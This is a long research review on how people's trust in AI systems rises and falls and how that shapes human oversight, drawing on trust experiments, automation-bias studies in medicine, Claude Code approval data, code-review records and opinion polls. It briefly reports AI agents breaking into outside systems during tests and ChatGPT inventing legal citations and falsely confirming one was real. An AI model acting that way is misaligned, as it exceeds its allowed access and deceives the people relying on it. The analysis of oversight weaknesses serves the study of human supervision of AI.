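### Who follows the model

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, tested whether everyone's trust moves this way. Each of their 130 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while also watching for people in photographs taken by drones, and could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each trial, but it was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Participants could rely on the detector or switch displays and check the photographs themselves. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials, which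 took about 30 minutes.

A statistical procedure then sorted the participants into three groups by their average trust and by how closely their ratings matched the model's predictions. Chung and Yang call those whose ratings closely matched the predictions "Bayesian decision makers", after a rule for updating beliefs. "Disbelievers" distrusted the detector throughout, and the ratings of "oscillators" jumped up and down.

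| Type | People | Typical error of the model, in points out of 100 | Trials in which they checked the photographs | Trials in which they followed the detector without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 6 | 51% | 42% |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 6 | 78% | 18% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 24 | 54% | 40% |

Guo and Yang had found the same three types among their 39 participants, and *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) had found them among 45 people who searched simulated houses with a drone's advice. The three studies are not fully independent, because X. Jessie Yang worked on all of them and they sorted people by much the same measures. The procedure also classes people as oscillators mainly because the model predicts their ratings badly, which may happen for several reasons.

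Across all 130 participants, failures had an average weight of 2.57 and successes 1.64, but most of this apparent negativity bias came from the disbelievers, who gave failures about 15 times the weight of successes. The 91 Bayesian decision makers gave failures slightly less weight on average (1.88) than successes (2.21). A person with that group's average values would still lose about one and a half times as much trust from an early failure as they would gain from an early success, but only because their trust started at 0.64 and had further to fall than to rise.

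These results suggest that large swings in trust caused by a person's own experience are fairly uncommon, since 14 of the 130 people (11%) oscillated. Even if all 14 had lost 50 points of trust at the same moment, the group's average would have fallen by about 5 points. In practice, their ups and downs would come at different times and largely cancel out. A large swing across a whole population would probably require something that affects ordinary users at the same time, such as a widely reported failure.

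There are two exceptions. The first is a product that has just gained millions of customers. Many of its users are new, and new users have small totals in the Beta model, so early failures can change their trust a lot. The second is an organisation in which one person decides how closely to watch a system. If that person is an oscillator, nobody else's steadier judgement offsets the swings in their trust.

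Organisations can't yet screen people for these trust types with much confidence. Chung and Yang used seven traits, including extraversion, neuroticism and expectations of technology, to predict whether someone was a Bayesian decision maker, a disbeliever or an oscillator, and their method was right 70% of the time. Labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would also have been right for about 70% of the full sample, though the method did identify most of the disbelievers and oscillators in a small test group.

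### Five confident mistakes

Participants risk nothing when they rate their trust, so some researchers have had them bet money instead. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues showed people a question, an AI system's answer and the system's stated confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises so nobody could look up the answers. The AI was simulated, so the results depend on how people behaved in 2023, not on how good any model was then.

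One group saw 60 calibrated items. The answers were right 70% of the time, and the stated confidence was generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Another group saw 10 calibrated items, then 5 wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, and then 45 more calibrated items.

The five mistakes had a lasting effect. The group that saw them later bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the comparison group. They also judged the AI's answers correctly less often (78% versus 89%) and earned less per item (4.0 cents versus 5.2). The possible gain on each bet equaled the possible loss, so anyone who judged the answers better than chance would have earned the most, on average, by betting the full 10 cents every time. Both groups bet too cautiously, and seeing the five mistakes made people more cautious.

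In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident mistakes. One mistake lowered bets by about half a cent, which could have been chance. Five lowered them by 1.4 cents, and seven or nine lowered them no further. In the last 20 items, people who had seen five mistakes judged 90% of the answers correctly, compared with 92% for people who had seen none, but they bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8. They had relearned when to believe the system but had not regained the confidence to act on it, which is under-reliance.

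Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. When the confident mistakes were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. This may be sensible if the same model answers both. But many products combine several models behind one name, and a failure in one could lead users to distrust parts that work well.

### When the error comes and how much harm it could do

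In the Beta model, every failure counts the same, and the order of events does not affect final trust. For example, thirteen successes and one failure produce the same final trust whenever the failure occurs.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found otherwise. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one mistake, a false alarm about something harmless, which came first, last or at a random point. The false alarm was severe for some people and minor for others, and a comparison group saw no mistakes.

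Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.03 in the high-severity conditions and 3.27 in the low-severity ones. One participant wrote that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last.

The evidence for an effect of timing is weaker than the evidence for an effect of severity. In comparisons between individual conditions, a severe late mistake lowered trust significantly in the military setting but not in the social media one. Earlier robot studies cited by Freel and colleagues also conflict on timing. Late failures damaged trust most in one study, and severe early failures did in another. Participants rated their trust only once, soon after the final image, so those who saw an early mistake may have lost trust and regained it, or may never have lost much.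 A single rating also can't show whether a late mistake would still have mattered a week later.

If recent errors count for more than older ones, the date of a review could affect its result. A hospital committee might restrict a diagnostic tool if it met the day after the tool made a serious mistake, but not if it met a month later and reviewed the same record.

### Algorithm aversion

The best-known account of how people react to machine errors is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) cite their work in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* as evidence that people may rely on an algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes.

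Relying less on an AI system that has just failed is often sensible. It becomes a mistake when people turn instead to a human expert or their own judgement, and that alternative is wrong more often. To establish harmful aversion, researchers therefore need to know how accurate the alternative is, as well as whether reliance fell.

People also lose trust in human experts after seeing them make errors. Kim and colleagues had 157 people plan a term's courses with an adviser in an online simulation. Some advisers overlooked an invalid course. In some versions an AI assistant caught the error, either because the adviser asked it to check or because it monitored the conversation automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but those who had seen an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. Trust in the AI did not rise when it caught the error.

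The result suggests that an AI system may get little credit for preventing other people's failures. But each participant had only one session with an adviser, and a long record of corrections might have had more effect.

### Apologies and explanations

Developers can try to restore trust after a failure, which researchers call trust repair. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students did construction-style tasks with a four-legged robot. Their average trust beforehand was 65 out of 100. It rose to 77 after the robot delivered a block and displayed a happy face, then fell to 57 after the robot failed. When the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, trust rose to 66. In a second task, where the robot counted bricks, trust was 74 after a success, 54 after a failure and 62 after an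 apology.

These small-scale swings all happened within a session of at most two hours. It is less clear that the apology caused the recovery, because every participant received one. Some of the shock might have worn off without it.

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused a request for help halfway through. Half of the players saw only a message that the robot was busy. The others learned that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, the robot resumed helping after 30 seconds.

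The explanation did not soften the initial drop in trust, which fell from 7.95 to 4.74 out of 10 among players who received it and from 8.11 to 4.26 among those who did not. By the end of the game, players who received the explanation had regained nearly all of their lost trust, reaching 7.89, while those who only saw the robot go back to work had regained about half, reaching 6.21.

An explanation and an apology give people different evidence. The firefighting robot's explanation was true within the game and gave players a good reason to think the robot was still on their side. An apology for dropping a block is no evidence that the robot won't drop the next one. Naderi and colleagues' more detailed ratings fit this distinction. After the first apology, ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication recovered strongly, but ratings of its competence recovered only in part. If a supervisor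 checks a robot less because it apologised well, the apology has made the supervisor's trust less well calibrated.

### Drifting towards the machine's answer

Trust can also change without a dramatic failure. In *The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, Kyootai Lee and three co-authors summarise six studies in which participants estimated a company's credit rating, saw an AI system's suggestion and decided whether to change their answer. Participants did this for 30 rounds over three sessions and received feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's.

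Over time, the estimates participants made before seeing the AI's suggestion moved closer to what it would suggest. Participants also came to rely more on its advice, although most final answers still fell between their first estimate and the AI's. When they also saw the company's rating from the previous year, they followed the AI more readily if its suggestion was close to that rating.

Participants held on to their own views slightly more firmly when the advice came from a human than when it came from an AI, which is some evidence against a general aversion to algorithms. Those who moved further towards the AI's suggestion also made smaller errors.

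Learning to think like an AI system could be less helpful where a person's job is to catch its mistakes. A loan officer who has done so will probably overlook some of the same things as the system, so their agreement becomes weaker evidence that the system is right. The officer can therefore become more accurate but less useful as a check on the system.

### From the laboratory to working life

Most of these experiments were short. The betting game took about 7 minutes on average, the image study 14, the firefighting game 20 and Chung and Yang's drone task 30. They are good evidence that a person's trust can drop within minutes and that part of the drop can outlast dozens of good results, but they cannot show whether a drop lasts until the following month. Over that time, someone who uses a system occasionally may forget a failure, or may hear about it again from colleagues.

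Nearly all the systems were simulated, and their underlying ability stayed constant apart from planned failures. Guo and Yang list constant ability among their model's assumptions. This matters because, in the model, trust adjusts more slowly the longer someone has used a system. Suppose the programmer has used her assistant for 1,000 tasks, it has succeeded on 90% of them, and her trust is 0.78. An update then makes it fail half the time. After another 100 tasks, her predicted trust is 0.72, far above the 0.29 where it would eventually settle. A colleague who had used the assistant for only 50 tasks before the update would be down to 0.42 after the same 100 tasks.

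Long experience keeps the programmer from overreacting to one failure, but in the model it also makes her slow to notice that the assistant has got worse. A real programmer might decide after a bad week that the old record no longer applies and start again. Experiments in which the system never changes cannot measure how often people do this.

Researchers also can't observe trust directly. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates a user's trust from the user's ratings and whether they adopt its answers, and they stress that the result is only an estimate. Ratings and adoption can disagree, as they did in the experiment on AI errors that Fike and colleagues reviewed.

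Chung and Yang's oscillators are a similar case. Their trust ratings fluctuated, but they checked the photographs in 54% of trials, close to the 51% for the steady majority. These figures cover the whole session, so we can't tell from them whether the oscillators checked more when their trust dipped or whether only their ratings changed.

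## How a supervisor's trust affects the quality of checking

Changes in trust matter for oversight if they change which errors a supervisor catches. A supervisor who trusts an AI system too much may miss its errors because she stops checking (automation complacency), or because she checks but accepts its answer despite evidence against it (automation bias). Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on both in aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both by how people divide limited attention. A supervisor who trusts a system too little overrides correct answers.

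### One reviewer at three levels of trust

Suppose an AI tool decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer spends six minutes on each claim she checks, and unchecked decisions stand.

If a supervisor's trust in the tool is high, she checks 100 claims at random. They include 5 of the errors, and she corrects 3 but accepts the other 2. If her trust matches what the tool can do, she knows which kinds of claim it handles badly and checks 300 of those. They include 40 errors, and she corrects 36. If her trust is low, she checks every claim and corrects 45 errors, but she also overturns 95 of the tool's 950 correct decisions.

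| Reviewer's trust | Errors missed | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions after review | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 47 | 1 | 48 | 10 |
| Matched | 14 | 5 | 19 | 30 |
| Low | 5 | 95 | 100 | 100 |

Without any review, 50 decisions would be wrong. The high-trust reviewer spends ten hours and removes two of these errors, while the low-trust reviewer spends a hundred hours and doubles the number of errors. Nearly all of the high-trust reviewer's misses (45) come from complacency, and 2 come from automation bias.

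The ranking depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error does more than ten times the harm of a wrongful override, low trust does less damage than matched trust, leaving aside the extra 70 hours. That could be true of a cancer-screening tool. Even then, the low-trust reviewer would do better if she checked everything but demanded stronger evidence before overturning a decision.

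An auditor who saw only approval rates could not tell good reviewing from bad. The high-trust reviewer approves 99.6% of the tool's decisions and the matched reviewer approves 95.9%, but 99.6% would be the right rate for a tool that made four errors in every thousand decisions.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Experiments can measure automation bias directly because the researchers know which advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which made the product credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

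Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 of doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, which about 70% did. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since every participant had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

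Two studies of pathologists found much smaller effects. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, or one for every ten wrong answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 AI-supported assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

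The damage from wrong advice depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often people adopt it. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points on the images with wrong suggestions, which lowered their accuracy over all 40 later images by about 18 points. In the lung study, 2.3% of the answers were wrong and doctors adopted about a tenth of those, so the damage was about 0.2 points. The mammogram result is poor evidence of the total harm in practice, because few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, but it is better evidence that experts who have just seen ten correct answers can stop using their own knowledge.

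People also seem to defer more when an answer is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports this pattern and says that the AI's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. If so, oversight tends to be weakest on the difficult cases where organisations most want a human reviewer.

### After the AI has misled someone

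Overreliance can turn into under-reliance within a few minutes. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, had 1,511 people predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants gave a first estimate, saw an AI system's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

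weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a person's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%. A final estimate of 55% gives a weight of 0.75. A final estimate of 70% gives 1.5 because the person went past the AI's estimate, and 30% gives −0.5 because the person moved away from it.

Some participants learned after each prediction what the couple had decided. This feedback increased reliance on the AI more consistently than explanations of its reasoning did. But it barely improved predictions, partly because it led people both to overshoot the AI's advice and to go against it. When people had followed the AI and its estimate turned out worse than their own first guess, they trusted it significantly less in later tasks and often moved away from its advice, which made their predictions worse.

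The researchers chose a task at which AI outperforms people, so moving away from the AI's answer did more harm than ignoring it would have. One couple's decision is also weak evidence against a forecaster, since well-calibrated forecasts of 70% are wrong three times in ten. The analysis of what happened after a misleading answer was exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for the pattern after collecting the data. Each participant also made only ten scored predictions with the AI.

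### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer may also follow some advice too readily and other advice too little. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes one form of this, "selective adherence", in which people follow an algorithm's advice more when it fits a stereotype they hold. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert.

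None of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments found that people deferred to the algorithm more than to the human expert. In the second, with 904 members of the public, participants followed advice more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this effect. It took place soon after the Dutch benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

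The experiments are evidence of selective adherence among citizens, and possible evidence that a widely publicised failure can improve oversight. They can't show that the scandal caused the difference between citizens and civil servants, because no comparable group of civil servants took part before it. Civil servants might have been more careful all along.

Selective adherence would be hard to spot in an agency's records. A reviewer who overturns 5% of decisions may look well calibrated, even if she checks carefully when the algorithm accuses someone like her and accepts its other accusations with little scrutiny.

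### Do rules that require human oversight give false assurance?

Ben Green argues that such evidence undermines a common kind of regulation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, and the people who chose or built the algorithm may escape it.

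Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that people are bad at some kinds of oversight and competent at others. Pathologists in the lung study resisted about nine in ten wrong answers, whereas inexperienced radiologists accepted most. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions under which oversight can work. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough understanding of the system and the situation, self-control, and suitable intentions. This narrows Green's claim but supports his remedy, since someone still has to test whether a given reviewer meets these conditions.

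Others defend human review for reasons besides accuracy, such as the view that someone refused a benefit should be able to talk to a person. That is a good reason to keep a human in the process, but it doesn't justify counting the reviewer as a safeguard against the system's errors. Green is right that a rule requiring a reviewer is weak evidence of safety until someone has measured what the reviewer catches.

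### What users of a coding agent approve

Coding agents, which write and run code on a user's computer, provide an unusually detailed record of human oversight. Many ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic, an AI company, has published figures on how people supervise its agent, Claude Code.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether users read the requests, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. To find out, the company commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

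The testers also got worse over a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fifty harmless requests in a row would raise trust in the Beta model, but they would also bore or tire anyone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of trust from that of boredom or fatigue. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also using the results to argue for a product change that would have an automated checker review most commands instead of the user.

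The automated checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Of the 116 it let through, the human testers caught 6, or about 5%. Requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. An organisation that adds a human reviewer to an automated one should measure how many of the machine's misses the human catches, since the human is useful only for those errors.

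Yet the same users pay attention to other decisions, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Plans come up less often than permission requests and concern things the user cares about, such as what the program should do. The contrast fits the view that complacency depends on how people divide their limited attention, and it suggests that oversight improves when a system asks for fewer, more meaningful decisions. But users may also reject plans because they want something different, so the rejection rate is little evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous plan.

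Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes over a longer period. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Meanwhile, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

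Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may come from users who have turned off permission requests and so have to interrupt to stop a command they dislike, where a new user could refuse permission. Users also interrupt for many reasons. About 32% of interruptions supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% come when the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much.

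The figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and users who distrust the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session, so some of the pattern may come from who stays. The product also asked before each action by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked.

The best sign that supervisors learn to trust an agent for good reason comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which makes sense if the agent needed less correction. The figures for customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models are less reassuring. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where mistakes are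 probably harder to spot.

### What developers say and what reviewers do

ADTmag reports that 46% of programmers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and only 3% highly trusted it, though 47% used the tools every day. In the 2026 survey, 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents did so daily, according to Stack Overflow. The 2026 figure covers only people who use those tools, so the two figures can't show whether daily use grew. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow changed the survey's question about AI use in 2026, and that the respondents are not a random sample of developers.

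The share with a favourable view of AI tools fell from above 70% in 2023 and 2024 to 60% in 2025, The Decoder reports. It recovered only slightly, to 62%, in 2026, so the drop so far looks more lasting than temporary.

Using AI heavily while distrusting it is safe if people check the output they use. Many developers say they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, but company records are better evidence of how often they check.

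*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. Ten months later, output per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 pull requests a month, and AI had written about 90% of them.

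Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many went without any human review.

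The details suggest that the cause was workload rather than growing trust in AI. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to review, and the company began to approve some changes automatically. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to receive human review than the others. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. If reviewers had become complacent about AI code in particular, they would probably have commented on it less and accepted it faster.

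Quality did not visibly collapse either. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. We would expect reversals to rise if the new process missed many serious errors that the old level of human review caught. But reversals reflect only the problems that someone notices and chooses to undo. He and colleagues say they can't rule out problems such as hidden defects or hard-to-maintain code, and some of these would take longer than ten months to appear.

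AI seems to have changed whose work gets checked in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most AI-assisted changes were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even a project's core members. For changes written without AI, contributors without ownership waited longer. Lighter checking may have been appropriate if the AI-assisted changes were mostly small and routine. Otherwise, reviewers may have assumed that polished code came from a competent author.

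### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have had clear public warnings about relying on AI without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and newspapers around the world covered the story.

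Invented citations kept appearing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with them, which contained more than 500 decisions by late 2025 and was growing daily. Anyone can look up a case in a legal database within minutes, so these errors are much easier to catch than a subtle mistake in a mammogram.

The growing count shows that one notorious failure did not end the practice. The warnings may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If that number grew twentyfold while the number with invented citations grew tenfold, the share of careless filings would have halved. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more likely to look for invented cases, which would raise the count even if carelessness stayed the same. Many of the filings with invented citations came from people without a lawyer,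 who may never have heard of the earlier cases.

A court could settle much of this by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year. If the rate of invented citations dropped after a well-publicised fine and then climbed again, the fine would have made lawyers more cautious only temporarily. A steady decline would suggest that lawyers had learned. Counts of known cases can't show which of these happened.

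### Complacency or justified learning?

The records do not support a single explanation for reduced checking. Complacency best explains how people handle permission requests, since most testers approved a plainly dangerous command and did so more often as the session went on. At the company that doubled its output, workload and policy explain more than trust does. It is unclear whether the slow rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users reflects complacency or learning, because the published figures do not link each user's approvals to the errors that got through.

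Planting known errors is the most direct way to tell whether supervisors check less because they have learned where an AI tool is reliable or because they have become complacent. Suppose a hospital's doctors once checked 60% of a tool's readings and now check 30%. If they have learned where the tool is reliable, they should still catch most planted errors of the kinds it tends to make, because the readings they no longer check are the easy ones. If they have become complacent, they should miss more errors of every kind. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, and the hospital must make sure none reaches a patient.

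Organisations could also check a random sample of the decisions that no one reviewed. If an auditor examines 300 and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one error in a sample that size about 95% of the time. This works for common mistakes but not for very rare, destructive ones. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one command in 100,000 would delete a company's data, an auditor would have to examine about 300,000 commands. Planting errors is more practical for failures that rare.

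Software updates offer another test of whether users adjust their checking to a system's performance, and the companies that run AI systems already have much of the data for it. When an update makes a system worse at some task, attentive users should start checking that task more within days or weeks, and check other tasks as much as before. Users who don't change their checking were probably not responding to the system's performance before the update either, even if their low level of checking happened to suit the earlier version.

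## Surveys of public opinion over time

Repeated surveys can show whether attitudes toward AI shift across a whole population at the same time, which experiments on individual users cannot. Because surveys measure attitudes, they are only indirect evidence of how closely anyone supervises an AI system.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) includes one of the longest survey series. Pew has asked Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

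| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The rise coincided with chatbots becoming widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused it.

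The change has lasted three years, which makes it a shift rather than a swing. Since 2023, the yearly changes have been 1, 1 and 2 points, well below Page and Shapiro's threshold of 6. However, yearly surveys could have missed a brief scare.

### Samples and wording

A poll's reliability depends partly on how the pollster finds people. Pew recruits its panel as a probability sample, picking home addresses at random so that nearly every American adult has a chance of selection (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Because the selection is random, statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the truth by chance. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error is at most about 1/√n, or 2.7 percentage points for 1,397 people. Pollsters also give some answers more weight so that the sample matches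 the population, which widens the margin. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a margin of 3.3 points for a sample of that size.

Many other polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and their errors can be much larger. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, 3% agreed.

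A poll's margin of error doesn't account for the effects of question wording. In March 2026, 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. At about the same time, 49% of respondents in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Annenberg offered "neither" as an answer, and 30% chose it, which probably explains most of the difference.

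Roser compares five American surveys, all with probability samples, and finds the same effect in questions about AI in general. Only 9% of respondents gave a positive answer in Pew's survey, which offered a middle answer, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's March poll, where people had to choose between more good and more harm. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones.

A change in question wording can look like a swing in opinion, as in Stack Overflow's surveys. In *Americans and AI 2026*, another Pew report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose 5 points, from 62% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026. Between those dates, in March 2025, Anderson and Bishop report that 47% had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. The 47% figure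 is not directly comparable with the other two, because the March 2025 survey asked about trust in "the U.S." alongside the European Union and China, while the other surveys both asked about confidence in the US government.

Pew's main series has a smaller problem of this kind. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition first, so comparisons with that year are less exact than comparisons between later years.

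### Age and party

The national average has been flat since 2023, but several groups within it have not. These are Pew's figures for the share of each age group that is more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
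| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern among adults under 30 has risen by 24 points since 2021, and the share who are more excited than concerned has fallen from 25% to 11%. Worry about jobs may be part of the reason. In 2026, 73% of this group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier.

Concern among people aged 50 to 64 comes closest to a swing, rising by 16 points in a year and then falling by 12 over the next three years. If this group makes up a quarter of Pew's 2026 sample, it contains about 870 people. Two samples of that size can easily differ by 5 or 6 points through chance and weighting, so a fall of 12 points is probably real. But picking out the most changeable of four groups after seeing the results is likely to exaggerate how much it changed.

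Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be worried about AI, a reversal since 2023. That year, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The figures were 50% and 51% in 2025, and Roser reports 49% and 56% in 2026. In an early 2026 release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, remarked on the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI." That fairly describes the levels of concern, since about half of each party is worried, but the trends are less reassuring because they have moved in opposite directions for three years.

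These changes matter for oversight because politicians answer to their own voters. Since 2023, Republican voters have become less worried about AI and Democratic voters more worried, so the pressure on legislators in both parties has changed even though the national level of concern has not.

### Polls before and after the 2026 incidents

Quinnipiac University polls American adults by calling random telephone numbers. It has asked three times whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share who expected more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, after AI companies had reported that their agents broke into outside systems during tests.

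This poll should have detected a large, lasting rise in general pessimism caused by the incidents, but it could easily have missed a smaller or briefer one. If the September sample was about as large as the one in March, the margin of error for the difference between the polls is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. The true change could then be anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3.

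The polls were also six months apart, so pessimism might have risen in August and faded by late September, or fallen all summer until the incidents pushed it back up. And because the question was about daily life, someone could be alarmed to read that an AI agent had broken into a company's computers and still answer that they expected a chatbot to be useful at home. In the September poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but a single figure can't show whether that concern had grown.

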